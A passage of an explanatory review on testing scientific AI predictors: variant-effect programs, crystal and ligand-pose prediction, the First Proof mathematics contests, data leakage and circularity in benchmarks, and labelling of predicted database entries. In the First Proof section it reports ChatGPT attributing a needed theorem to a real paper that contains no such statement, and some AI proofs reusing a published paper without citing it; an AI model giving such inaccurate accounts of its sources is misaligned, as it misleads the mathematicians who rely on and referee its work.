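AlphaMissense and VARITY_R both had an AUROC of 0.88 (0.5 would be chance). ClinPred and MetaRNN reached 0.92, but they use a variant's frequency in the population as an input, and the benign variants in the test were more common than the pathogenic ones. A geneticist with a patient who has a rare disease usually needs to separate pathogenic variants from very rare benign ones, and ClinPred and MetaRNN did noticeably worse at that, though they still beat most others. The version of BayesDel that uses frequency data was better overall than the version without it, but worse on the rarest benign variants.

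Three other results bear on how to read the headline scores:

- **Missing predictions.** EVE had no score for 37% of the variants. Of the 26 predictors that Rastogi and colleagues examined most closely, 23 did better on the 4,769 variants that all of them could score, so a program that skips variants may be skipping the hard ones.
- **The source of the answers.** Every predictor did worse when the pathogenic variants came from HGMD, which collects them from research papers, than when they came from ClinVar. Some of HGMD's variants are probably harmless, so some of the apparent mistakes may be correct.
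- **Knowing only the gene.** A crude model gave every variant in a gene the same score, the share of that gene's previously classified variants that were pathogenic. It reached an AUROC of 0.74 without looking at the variant at all.

Given that last figure, 0.88 is weaker evidence that a program can tell two variants of the same gene apart. When Rastogi and colleagues used equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants from each gene, many predictors trained on clinical classifications did worse, but AlphaMissense did not.

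The best program also depends on the job. A program called MISTIC did well when false alarms had to stay below 5%, as in a clinical report, but poorly when it had to catch at least 95% of pathogenic variants, as in a first search through a patient's genome. None of these rankings gives the probability that a particular variant is pathogenic. A laboratory still needs the clinical calibration for that.

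### Molecular crystals, and the gap for inorganic ones

The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre has run blind tests of predictions since 1999 for crystals of organic molecules, such as drugs. Chemists supply crystals whose structures they have solved but not published. Each team receives a diagram of the molecule and submits a list of ways copies of it might pack together. Prediction is difficult because many packings have nearly the same energy, and one molecule can form several crystals.

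The seventh test, published in 2024, had seven targets. Many teams found the known structures of a small agricultural chemical, but few succeeded on the more complicated targets. Two teams correctly predicted that a crystal would be disordered, which nobody had done in a blind test before. That is encouraging because the A-Lab and MatterGen both had trouble with disorder, but seven targets are too few to give a success rate for any kind of compound.

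Inorganic crystal discovery has no established contest of this kind. The closest is Kang and colleagues' set of registered forecasts, but its hidden answers came from DFT calculations, not experiments.

Chemists could easily copy the molecular contest by holding back newly solved inorganic structures and giving teams only the composition. This would show whether a model finds the right arrangement of atoms and recognises disorder, but not how many predicted crystals are impossible to make, because somebody has already made every target.

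### First Proof's first batch and the dispute over human help

Mathematicians often prove small results on the way to a larger one and leave them unpublished for months. First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, uses these results as test problems. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues set ten such problems in *First Proof* and kept their own proofs encrypted for just over a week.

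When the organisers tried public models themselves, they got a confident proof of every problem, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. A nearly identical proof of one of the two, problem 9, turned out to exist already, which makes that success less informative than the other. A sketch of a proof of problem 1 was also on an archived copy of its author's website, but the models failed to complete it.

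Outside entrants claimed more. OpenAI at first thought six of its ten proofs were probably right, but lowered that to five after experts faulted its proof of problem 2. It was harder to determine how much of the work the model had done. The rules barred human mathematical input, but nobody enforced them. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) says that company staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, asked the model to expand proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of a few attempts for some problems. OpenAI concedes that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation.

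Choosing among attempts can make a large difference. If a model has a 30% chance of proving a result each time and an expert can recognise a correct proof, four independent attempts raise the chance to

1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%.

That is a fair measure of what the model and the expert can do together, but it overstates what a reader can expect from a single unexamined proof.

The entries were not formally graded, so there is no firm count of the problems solved. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, estimated that the entrants together solved about six to eight of the ten (Johnson, 2026, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*). Harvard FAS says some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet.

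### The refereed batches

For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran every system themselves. Under the rules described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), each system had to use publicly available models and had 24 hours to answer all ten problems, with no further human input. Thirty specialists then graded the proofs, two or three to each proof, without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it needed at most minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor if the referee was so confident a specialist could fix it that they saw no need to check the correction.

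Nature called it the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. A third batch followed in October, with scores from −1 to 1 and a pass mark of 0.5. *ProofCouncil*, *MerLean*, *Siege*, *Humanize* and the UCLA and Princeton entries are harnesses, programs that call a model many times and check its work:

| System | Batch | Proofs submitted | Passed |
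|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | June | 9 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | June | 10 | 5 |
| UCLA Moonshot | June | 10 | 5 |
| Princeton Momus | June | 10 | 1 |
| ProofCouncil | October | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 10 | 7 |
| MerLean | October | 10 | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | October | 5 | 3 |
| Humanize (open-weight model) | October | 10 | 0 |

The October scores come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). In June, 22 of 39 proofs failed. Referees rejected 19 and asked for major revisions to three. In October, 22 of 45 failed. At least five of the rejected June proofs included an admission that they were incomplete. Technical faults also corrupted some of Momus's runs.

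In each of ChatGPT's five failures in June, the proof relied at its hardest step on a citation or an appeal to standard arguments that did not establish that step. On problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to a real paper that contains no such statement. On problem 5, it cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", an error that Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would struggle to find. For a reader with little time, the source for the hardest step is therefore the best thing to check first.

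Correct proofs had citation problems too. First Proof had kept the answer to problem 2 hidden, but a similar answer was already in a published paper by the problem's author, Richard Schwartz. Several solutions followed that paper closely enough to reuse his labels, and two of them never cited it.

The October batch introduced negative scores to discourage wrong answers. Suppose a correct proof earns 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0. A system with a probability *p* of being right then expects

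*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

from submitting, so it should submit only when *p* is above one half. Siege withheld five answers, but only three of its other five passed, a lower rate than Astra's seven out of ten. The numbers are tiny, yet they give no sign that Siege's caution made its remaining proofs more reliable.

Running more checks did help ProofCouncil, but it also cost more. On the nine problems that it answered in June, ProofCouncil solved six at about $350 a problem, while a single ChatGPT query solved four at about $12 a problem, according to *ProofCouncil* (2026). In October, ProofCouncil spent $1,888 on the whole batch, compared with $36 for Astra, according to First Proof (2026).

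The rise between June and October is harder to interpret because the problems changed along with the models. In June the organisers had discarded any problem that weaker models could solve, which made the batch harder than an ordinary selection of small research results. But every problem had a known proof of at most 8 pages in June and 12 in October, whereas an open problem may have no short proof, or no proof at all.

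### How close the contests come to everyday use

| Contest | Who holds the answers | Size of a round | Main difference from bulk use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP | Experimental laboratories | 87 domains in the 2020 analysis | Proteins that experimenters chose and could solve |
| CAMEO | The Protein Data Bank, for a few days | About 20 proteins a week | The same, with many familiar folds |
| CAGI missense challenge | Nobody, until laboratories classify the variants | 10,456 variants | Variants with enough evidence to classify |
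| Molecular-crystal test | Chemists | 7 targets | Crystals that somebody has already made |
| First Proof | The problems' authors | 10 problems | Short proofs that somebody has already found |

CAGI comes closest, because it tests a sample of the same precomputed scores that laboratories download. It is also by far the largest. It is weaker on independence, because laboratories may have consulted prediction programs when they classified the variants, and one of the assessment's designers, Nilah Ioannidis, had led the development of REVEL, one of the programs tested.

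First Proof has strong safeguards. It publishes the referees' reports and the systems' logs, and in June it barred the problems' authors from working for AI companies during the project. It accepts unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose systems it tests, but says it does not use the money to pay its editorial board.

The contest's results are a poor guide to OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts. Astra solved seven out of ten set problems, but a reader of the release needs to know what share of the published proofs are right. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. Those solutions came from a different model, and OpenAI had already left out most of the problems it tried, a selection that no contest has tested.

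*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) samples conjectures at random from recent papers to avoid unrepresentative questions. Since nobody knows the answers, specialists must still judge any proof that a model produces.

They could do the same for a random sample of OpenAI's manuscripts. In October, First Proof's thirty referees graded 45 proofs in two days, or about 1.3 person-days per proof. At that pace, the same group could grade 100 manuscripts in four or five days. It would actually take longer, because many of the manuscripts are longer than a First Proof answer, but grading the sample would give the first sound estimate of how many of the 722 are wrong.

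## When the test data are not independent of the prediction

Contest organisers can keep their answers secret, but most published accuracy figures come from answers that anyone could look up. A predictor can do well on such a test and still be poor on new cases. In data leakage, information about the test cases reaches the model during training. In circularity, the evidence used to judge a prediction depends on the same data or method as the prediction. Each takes two common forms:

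| Fault in the test | Typical case |
|---|---|
| Leakage: the same item is in the training and test data | A variant that the program saw, with its classification, during training |
| Leakage: close relatives are in both | A drug in a protein pocket, when a similar drug in a similar pocket was in the training data |
| Circularity: the answers come partly from the predictor | A ClinVar classification that counted the program's own score as evidence |
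| Circularity: the reference shares the predictor's assumptions | DFT energies used to test a network trained on DFT energies |

Suppose a model has memorised 60 of 100 test answers and gets half of the other 40 right. It scores 80%, but someone who uses it on new cases should expect 50%.

### The same variant or the same gene

In *The evaluation of tools used to predict the impact of missense variants* (2015), Grimm, Azencott and colleagues compared 10 programs on five datasets and described two problems, which geneticists now call type 1 and type 2 circularity. Both count as leakage in the table above. In type 1, the same variants appear in the training and test data. In type 2, the test variants are new, but the program has trained on other variants of the same protein. Grimm and colleagues showed that a comparison can rank an affected program above better ones if it ignores these problems.

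Type 1 is common enough to change which program a laboratory would choose. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Performance of Prediction Algorithms* (2022) tested seven machine-learning programs with and without the overlapping variants. All seven scored notably higher when these variants were included, and their ranking changed.

Removing the overlap requires a list of what each program trained on. *Clinical significance of genetic variation in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* (2022) tried to remove it for ten leading programs. REVEL and FATHMM had taken their pathogenic variants from HGMD, whose licence kept the lists private. The researchers rebuilt ClinPred's training set from the published description but could not be sure it was right. Programs that combine other programs are even harder to check. REVEL uses 13 of the 25 programs tested in *Evaluation of in silico algorithms for use with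 ACMG/AMP clinical variant interpretation* (2017), so a test variant could influence REVEL's predictions if any of those 13 had trained on it.

Type 2 is harder to notice. Imagine a program that has learned only which genes are disease genes and calls every variant in those genes pathogenic. Test it on 1,000 variants that it has never seen:

| | Pathogenic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In genes it knows as disease genes | 450 | 50 | 500 |
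| In other genes | 50 | 450 | 500 |

The program classifies 900 of the 1,000 variants correctly and has an AUROC of 0.90. But it gives every variant in a gene the same score, so it cannot help a geneticist who already suspects a gene and wants to know whether her patient's variant has damaged it. Clinical calibration might not reveal the problem either. The program flags 90% of the pathogenic variants and 10% of the harmless ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. The threshold for moderate evidence is only 5.79, so if the calibration pools all genes, a flag from this program could count for two points.

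Real programs learn a weaker version of this. *Enhancing missense variant pathogenicity prediction with protein language models using VariPred* (2024) tested programs on variants from two sets of proteins, "pure" ones, whose known variants are all pathogenic or all harmless, and mixed ones. It scored the programs by a correlation that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. FATHMM's score fell from 0.327 on pure proteins to 0.183 on mixed ones, and that of MetaLR, which uses FATHMM's scores among others, fell from 0.221 to 0.187. VariPred scored 0.466 on the mixed proteins, though its own developers reported that figure.

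### Classifications that already include the prediction

Take 100 variants that each have five points of clinical evidence, one short of "likely pathogenic". Under the points system about 80 of them should really be pathogenic. A program now gives supporting evidence, worth one point, to 75% of the pathogenic variants and 30% of the harmless ones:

- 60 pathogenic and 6 harmless variants reach six points, and laboratories enter all 66 in ClinVar as likely pathogenic.
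- 20 pathogenic and 14 harmless variants stay uncertain, so nobody includes them in a test.

The program missed a quarter of the pathogenic variants, and six of the classifications are wrong, but anyone who later tests it on these ClinVar entries will score it as correct on all 66.

Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that a similar problem may have inflated their CAGI results. They think the risk is greatest for the most recent classifications, because computational scores can now count for more as evidence. This is a difficulty for anyone who tests on recent variants to avoid type 1 overlap, because those variants' classifications are the most likely to depend on a program.

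A high population frequency is enough to classify a variant as benign, so a program that takes frequency as an input can reproduce the "harmless" label without learning anything about the protein. A different error arises with rare variants when a tester treats everything in gnomAD as harmless. Pejaver and colleagues estimate that about 44 of every 1,000 rare missense variants there are pathogenic. A perfect program would flag those 44 and get a false positive rate of 4.4%, while a program that had learned to call every observed variant harmless would miss them all and get a better score of 0%. AlphaMissense was trained on that same assumption, so it could gain from such a test.

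### Ligand poses close to the training data

AlphaFold 3 and similar "co-folding" models predict the structure of a protein together with a ligand, a small molecule, such as a drug, that binds to it. The bound ligand's position and shape are called its pose. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1 on a set of 2,600 protein–ligand complexes called Runs N' Poses. The Protein Data Bank released all of them after the models' training cut-off of 30 September 2021, so none could have been in the training data.

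For each complex, they then looked for the most similar one released before the cut-off. They scored similarity by multiplying the share of the binding pocket that the two had in common by a measure of how much the ligands overlapped in shape and chemistry. A training complex with 80% of the same pocket and a ligand overlap of 0.5 scores 40 out of 100. They counted a prediction as correct if the ligand was within 2 Å of its true position and its distances to nearby protein atoms were also accurate.

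All four models did worse as similarity fell. IPT Online's *Co-Folding Models* reports a success rate of about 20% for the most novel poses, but this figure is imprecise because there are so few such poses. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a public version of the benchmark, has 2,073 complexes, of which only 76 have a similarity below 20. With 76 cases, an observed rate of 20% would be consistent with a true rate from about 13% to 30%.

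To test whether the novel complexes were just harder, Škrinjar and colleagues used ordinary docking software, which searches for a good physical fit, to put the ligands back into their experimental protein structures. The software did about equally well at every level of similarity to the training complexes. They also tried copying the ligand's pose from the most similar training complex. When they judged only the ligand's position, copying came close to AlphaFold 3's success rate at high similarity. Both results suggest that much of the models' success comes from memory.

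The models usually found the right pocket, even for novel complexes, but got the pose wrong. In one case, a kinase was in an inactive shape, but AlphaFold 3 predicted a different shape. Confidence scores were of limited help in identifying incorrect poses. When a test used equal numbers of correct and incorrect poses, the scores from three of the four models classified fewer than 75% of them correctly.

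More training data has not yet solved this problem. Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 additional PDB entries, so more of the test complexes resembled its training data, but its results on the rest did not noticeably improve. In *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*, Walters reports the same weakness in two newer models, PEARL and a preview of OpenFold3.

*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, from October 2026, provides some evidence on the other side. It concludes that co-folding can reproduce the poses of ligands unlike those in the training data. AlphaFold 3 put the centre of the ligand within 2.5 Å of the correct position in 449 of 489 structures (92%), compared with 80% for a docking program. But a predicted ligand can meet that threshold and still point the wrong way, and every structure was of the same viral protein.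 Drug designers have more reason for optimism when working on a well-studied pocket than on a new one.

### Binding strength and the cleaned PDBbind

Leakage is just as serious for predictions of how tightly a ligand binds. Developers usually train models for this task on PDBbind, a collection of about 19,000 complexes with measured binding strengths, and test them on the CASF benchmark. *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* (Graber, Stockinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that 49% of the CASF complexes had a close match in PDBbind, with a similar protein, ligand, pose and binding strength.

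They removed the matches, thinned out near-duplicates within the training data and called the result CleanSplit. They then retrained some models and tested them again on the 285 complexes of the 2016 benchmark. The errors below are on a logarithmic scale, where 1 means a tenfold error in binding strength:

| Method | Error after training on PDBbind | Error after training on CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
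| Average of the five most similar training complexes | 1.52 | 1.65 |
| Pafnucy | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| GEMS, Graber and colleagues' own model | 1.22 | 1.31 |
| GEMS with no information about the protein | 1.42 | 1.57 |

Pafnucy's typical error therefore rose from a factor of about 11 to about 30. Pafnucy was then not much better than averaging the values for five similar complexes, which involves no learning. In the last row, GEMS, trained on the original data, estimated how tightly a ligand binds to a protein without any information about the protein, and still beat several published models.

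The original version of GEMS had an error of 1.22 on the whole benchmark but 1.48 on the 144 complexes that had no close match in PDBbind, which implies an error of roughly 0.9 on the other 141. GEMS's own result on CleanSplit deserves some caution, because Graber and colleagues redesigned the model after a poor first attempt. If they used the benchmark to choose between designs, that result also overstates the model's accuracy.

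*HonestAffinity* (2026) reports similar drops on another cleaned version, which *Leak Proof PDBBind* (2023) introduced. For several published models, the correlation between predicted and measured strengths fell by 0.10 to 0.20.

### DFT tested on DFT

A network trained on DFT energies and tested on other DFT energies is never tested against nature, however carefully the developers separate the two sets. If the 11 meV error of GNoME's networks is unrelated to DFT's own 96 meV error, the two combine to roughly

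√(11² + 96²) = 97 meV per atom.

A network that reproduced DFT perfectly would still be off by 96. These errors partly cancel in comparisons of stability, but the benchmark cannot measure the remaining error.

The test can even penalise a correct answer. DFT wrongly predicts that the common compound LaMnO₃ is unstable, so a benchmark with DFT answers would reward a network for repeating that error and mark it down for calling the compound stable. Disorder has the same effect, since neither the network nor the DFT calculation represents it.

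For someone deciding which DFT calculations to run, a DFT benchmark is still the right test. Matbench Discovery tries to make the test realistic by taking its test crystals from a different source than its training crystals, rather than holding back a random part of one collection.

Duplicates can undo that separation. Several large databases started from the same experimental structures and added new crystals by swapping elements, so they often contain the same crystal under different names. Deleting entries with shared names doesn't remove these copies. Comparing files directly may miss them too, because the same crystal can be described with a repeating block twice as long, a different starting corner or its axes in another order, and two DFT calculations will give slightly different atomic positions. Software therefore has to compare structures within a tolerance, which misses copies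 if it is too tight and merges different crystals if it is too loose. Software can easily miss a match, as MatterGen's novelty check shows.

Kang and colleagues found overlap between Matbench Discovery's test crystals and Alexandria, which is a reason to ask how developers filtered their training data. Models trained on larger collections score higher, but the scores alone cannot show how much of the gain comes from modelling chemistry better and how much from having seen the test crystals. Training the same model with and without the matching crystals would separate the two effects.

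### The Erdős problems of October 2025

In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave ChatGPT a problem from Thomas Bloom's list, and it pointed him to a paper that already contained the answer. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used it to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. Sellke's post called the ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

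Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references he personally did not know about. Weil deleted his post. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, described the answers as scraped from the internet.

The mistake was in the reference, because Weil assumed that what one mathematician knew was all that mathematicians knew. This is not a criticism of Bloom's list, which takes a lot of expert work. Where a problem was ambiguous, Bloom also had to decide on the most sensible reading of what Erdős meant (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

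If an answer was already known, the claim that the result is new is weaker, but the theorem is no less reliable. If anything, a theorem that was already in a journal is safer to use, since referees have probably read the proof. Leakage in the ligand models removes the reason to believe their next prediction, whereas a reader can check a proof directly. Leakage still matters when judging whether a model can solve the next open problem, and the ten references were no evidence that it can.

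The Erdős results were good evidence that the model can search the literature, which The Decoder considered the most important part of the story. Solutions to obscure problems can go unnoticed for decades in papers that use different terminology. AI tools later helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to solved, mostly by finding existing work, according to a count on a webpage that Terence Tao started.

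### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | What it can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test only on items released after the training cut-off | Close relatives of older items, and labels that depend on predictors | Cheap, but each newer model needs newer test cases |
| Keep whole families or genes out of the training data | Relatives that the chosen measure of similarity does not recognise | Less training data, and a test that may be harder than the intended use |
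| Delete overlapping items | Overlap with undisclosed training data | Needs complete training lists and a good way to find matches |
| Make new measurements | Errors in the new experiment | Slow and expensive |

**Dates.** A training cut-off date alone is a weak safeguard when new items resemble old ones. About 75% of the ligands in Runs N' Poses had a similarity above 50 to something in the training data, as did 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters, an older and widely used benchmark. Each later cut-off also leaves fewer hard cases, because the structures added to the training data each year resemble some of the remaining cases.

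Splitting the data by family works only if families are defined well. Many developers treat proteins as unrelated if less than 40% of their sequences match, but Škrinjar and colleagues found numerous pairs below that limit with the same fold, pocket and binding mode. A split can also be too strict. A chemist who makes small changes to a known drug always works with close relatives of the training data, so a test that excludes them would understate how useful the model is to her. For variants, a tester can keep whole genes out of training or, as Rastogi and colleagues did, use equal numbers of pathogenic and harmless variants from each gene, so that recognising the gene does not improve a program's score. However, few genes have enough classified variants of both kinds to do this.

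**Deleting overlaps** can harm a model less than developers fear. CleanSplit leaves out 4% of the original training complexes because they resemble the test set and another 7.8% because they resemble each other. On the 144 test complexes with no close match in the original training set, GEMS had an error of 1.37 after training on the smaller set, down from 1.48. Graber and colleagues think the repetition had encouraged the model to memorise.

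**New measurements** are the only remedy in the table that can replace a reference that shares assumptions with the prediction. Large-scale assays provide them for variants, but *Variant effect prediction tools assessed using independent, functional assay-based datasets* noted in 2017 that suitable assays existed for only a minority of proteins. For crystals, new measurements mean making each candidate in a furnace and recording its diffraction pattern.

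Structural biologists routinely use date splits, and CASP has long kept its answers hidden. Tests that also account for similar ligands are newer. CAMEO and several model developers have adopted the Runs N' Poses data, but of the four models first tested on them, only Protenix came with a warning from its developers about memorisation. Geneticists routinely exclude variants that a program trained on, where they can find out which those are. They are less consistent about keeping the genes in the test separate from those in the training data. Only some, such as Chen and colleagues, remove the computational evidence from a classification before testing a program against it.

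In materials science, it is now standard on the main benchmark to take training and test crystals from separate sources, but predictions are still rarely compared with experiments. Mathematicians have turned to unpublished problems, as in First Proof, or to problems that a specialist believes are unsolved. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems that were open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. A forgotten paper could still contain an answer to one of these problems, so anyone who wants to call a solution new has to search the literature.

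## Labelling predicted entries in scientific databases

A tester who wants to keep predictions out of her reference data can usually identify them only by their labels in the database. If a prediction has no label, a biologist may cite it as a measurement, a developer may train the next model on it, and another database may copy it. After this happens a few times, several databases can contain the same result even though nobody has measured it.

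### How wrong protein functions spread

When a laboratory sequences a new gene, software usually guesses what its protein does by finding a similar protein in a database and copying the description. The new entry can then be the source for the next guess. If each copy is right 90% of the time and nobody corrects the errors, a description five copies away from the original experiment has a

0.9⁵ = 59%

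chance of being right. A reader who sees only the description can't tell how many copies away it is.

In *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009) measured how often four databases mislabelled enzymes. They took 37 well-studied enzyme families from six superfamilies (groups of related families) and checked whether the proteins assigned to each family had the sequence features needed for its reaction. In Swiss-Prot, where curators review the evidence, the error rate was close to zero for most families. In the other three databases (GenBank NR, TrEMBL and KEGG), average error rates ranged from 5% to 63% across the six superfamilies. For 10 of the 37 families, more than 80% of the assignments in at least one database were wrong. Mislabelling in GenBank NR also increased between 1993 and 2005.

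Most of the errors were overpredictions. Enzymes in one superfamily share a general chemical step but use it in different reactions, and the databases often named a specific reaction when the similarity justified only the general step.

Databases now record much more about where a description came from. UniProt marks entries in its Swiss-Prot section "reviewed" and those in its TrEMBL section "unreviewed", and tags individual statements with their evidence. The Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for protein functions, has a code, IEA, for annotations that software assigned without a curator checking each one, so developers can leave those out before training or testing a model. Since 2022 UniProt has also shown names that ProtNLM, a Google language model, predicts for otherwise uncharacterized proteins, and it tags those names with the model's name.

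The tags show which entries are predictions, but predictions still far outnumber experimental results. TrEMBL is hundreds of times larger than Swiss-Prot, so a user who ignores the tags will mostly read predictions.

### Protein structures

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) used to hold theoretical models as well as experimental structures. Its managers moved the models to a separate directory in 2002, and since 15 October 2006 they have not accepted purely theoretical ones. The coordinates in a new entry must be based substantially on measurements of a real sample.

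AlphaFold's developers benefited from this because they could assume that the structures they took from the PDB came from experiments. Jumper and colleagues also describe predicting structures for about 350,000 other sequences and deliberately training the network on the confident ones. Training on predictions can work when developers know which entries are predictions and can leave out the doubtful ones.

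Researchers can instead deposit theoretical models built for a particular study in ModelArchive, which the SIB Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics runs in Basel. Each model gets a permanent identifier, and depositors describe how they made it and supply estimates of its accuracy. The AlphaFold Database accepts no such deposits, because Google DeepMind and its partners produce all the entries. It opened in 2021 with about 360,000 structures and passed 200 million a year later.

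The latest expansion added protein complexes, but the website shows only the high-confidence ones. The rest are available by bulk download. They outnumber the high-confidence complexes by more than ten to one, so anyone who downloads them has to apply the website's cut-off themselves.

The RCSB, which runs the PDB's American website, has shown computed models beside experimental structures since 2022. It started with about a million models, a small part of the AlphaFold Database. A dark blue flask icon marks an experimental structure, and a light blue computer icon marks a computed model. Searches include computed models only if the user turns that option on. The site colours computed models by pLDDT, AlphaFold's score for local accuracy, from dark blue for very high confidence to orange for very low.

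A file downloaded from the AlphaFold Database is easy to misread. The PDB's older file format has a column for the B-factor, which describes how blurred an atom looks in an experiment, so a high value usually means the atom's position is less certain. The AlphaFold Database uses that column for pLDDT, a confidence score for which higher is better. A program that mistakes the file for an experimental structure will therefore treat a residue with a pLDDT of 95 as one of the most blurred in the protein. The file's header identifies it as an AlphaFold prediction, but the header is lost if a program saves only the lines that list the atoms.

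An experimental entry can also contain parts of a predicted structure, because crystallographers often start from an AlphaFold model. The PDB has a field for recording the starting model, but it applies to the whole entry and does not mark the segments where the map was too blurred to correct the model. A reader who relies on one of those segments can check its fit to the map in the entry's validation report.

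### Crystals

The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) began with measured structures and now also takes calculated ones from peer-reviewed papers. It labels the calculated structures as theoretical, and distinguishes crystals that exist only as predictions from recalculated versions of known ones. Users can select experimental and theoretical structures separately on the search form. Because the ICSD now includes predictions, an entry alone no longer shows that somebody has made the crystal. A developer who trained a synthesizability classifier on every entry would teach it that some purely hypothetical crystals can be made.

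The free Crystallography Open Database keeps measured and calculated structures in separate collections. Its main collection holds the measured structures, so visitors see those by default. Calculated structures go to the Theoretical Crystallography Open Database, which has standard fields for details of the calculation, such as the functional. Knowing the functional helps because a different one can change whether a crystal counts as stable, as the r²SCAN check of GNoME's crystals showed.

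Everything in the Materials Project is calculated. Even its entry for table salt gives atomic positions from DFT. Each material's page shows whether anyone has observed the crystal experimentally. The project decides this mainly by looking for a matching structure in the ICSD. The numbers on the page are calculated even when the crystal has been observed. An ordinary search returns both observed and hypothetical crystals unless the user filters them.

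The Materials Project includes some of GNoME's predicted crystals. Google DeepMind announced in 2023 that it was contributing GNoME's crystals, and the project began adding them in December 2024, with new r²SCAN calculations. By spring 2025 it had added tens of thousands, a small share of GNoME's 381,000. The added crystals appear alongside the project's other materials unless a user excludes them.

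A crystal's energy above the hull can rise when a new competing crystal is added to the database, so anyone who quotes this figure should give the database release it came from.

Crystallographers exchange structures in a text format called CIF. A CIF file exported from the Materials Project typically contains the size of the repeating block, its symmetry and the positions of the atoms, but omits the energy above the hull and the note on whether anyone has made the crystal. A student who puts the file in a folder with others from the Crystallography Open Database may soon be unable to tell which crystals exist.

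### Genetic variants

A ClinVar record is a claim by a named submitter, such as a diagnostic laboratory, about a variant and usually a particular disease. The archive's staff do not decide who is right. Instead, ClinVar gives each variant up to four stars for how much review its classification has had:

| Stars | Review |
|---|---|
| 0 | No criteria given for the classification, or no classification |
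| 1 | One submitter with stated criteria, or several who disagree |
| 2 | Several submitters with stated criteria who agree |
| 3 | An expert panel |
| 4 | A practice guideline |

The stars are easy to mistake for a confidence score. If two laboratories reached the same classification from the same AlphaMissense score and population data, it would get two stars, even though the second laboratory added no evidence. The stars also don't show whether a program's score helped decide the classification. Submitters can explain their evidence in a written summary, but many summaries are too brief for a tester to identify and remove the computational evidence.

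Raw predictor scores don't fit ClinVar's format. AlphaMissense scores a variant without naming a disease, and nobody has weighed the score against a patient's other evidence. AlphaMissense has also scored far more variants than the few million in ClinVar. Google DeepMind distributes the scores as separate files, and the AlphaFold Database displays them beside the predicted structures. Assay results have a similar problem, since they show what a variant did in one kind of cell. MaveDB stores all of an experiment's measurements with a description of the method, and a laboratory can cite the measurements in ClinVar as evidence for a classification.

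The tables laboratories use every day do not keep this separation. Annotation software puts information from many sources into one row per variant, so ClinVar's "likely pathogenic" can appear next to AlphaMissense's "likely pathogenic", which is much weaker evidence. ClinVar's download files keep the classification and the review status in different fields, so anyone who copies only the classification loses the stars that show its review status.

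ClinVar adds a version number to each submission, and submitters can revise or withdraw their claims. ClinGen can also have an outdated submission flagged, and ClinVar then stops counting it towards the variant's overall classification.

### Mathematical claims

If a theorem depends on a conjecture, mathematicians include the conjecture as a condition. Lean can enforce this. Its main library, mathlib, defines the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as a statement without asserting that it is true. A theorem that relies on it has to begin like this:

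`theorem result (h : RiemannHypothesis) : …`

Anyone who uses the theorem must then either prove the hypothesis or keep it as a condition of their own result. Deleting the hypothesis would normally break the proof, so this label is much harder to lose than a note in a file header. Mathlib also does not accept theorems that have `sorry` in place of a proof.

Most mathematical labels depend on a person. Thomas Bloom's Erdős site marks problems as open, proved or disproved, and notes when a solution has been checked in Lean. It also identifies some open problems that a single finite example could settle. "Open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, but Kevin Weil's post about GPT-5 described such problems as "open for decades", according to The Decoder.

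According to Infobae, OpenAI calls the manuscripts it released in its repository in October "raw research data" rather than polished papers. The Free Press Journal says OpenAI records corrections as new versions and keeps the earlier ones public. The news page that opens with Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that the three withdrawn manuscripts carry notices explaining the gap in each argument. The 14 revisions ranged from repairing proofs and clarifying hypotheses to correcting a single outdated citation.

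This is good practice because a mathematician who has already cited one of these papers can find out exactly what changed, though she still has to go back and look. Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, warns in The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* that errors are likely to spread as new results build on wrong ones. OpenAI traced one sign error through three manuscripts in its own repository within a day, but tracing an error through other people's papers would be much harder.

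OpenAI had also published a file called `formalization.yaml` for its ten results in August. According to noze, it lists 12 main theorems, with each one's exact name in Lean, the file containing it and the axioms it uses. A specialist who wants to check what Lean proved can start with 12 statements instead of 249 pages. The file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents did the reviewing, whereas "reviewed" alone would mislead readers into thinking that people had done it.

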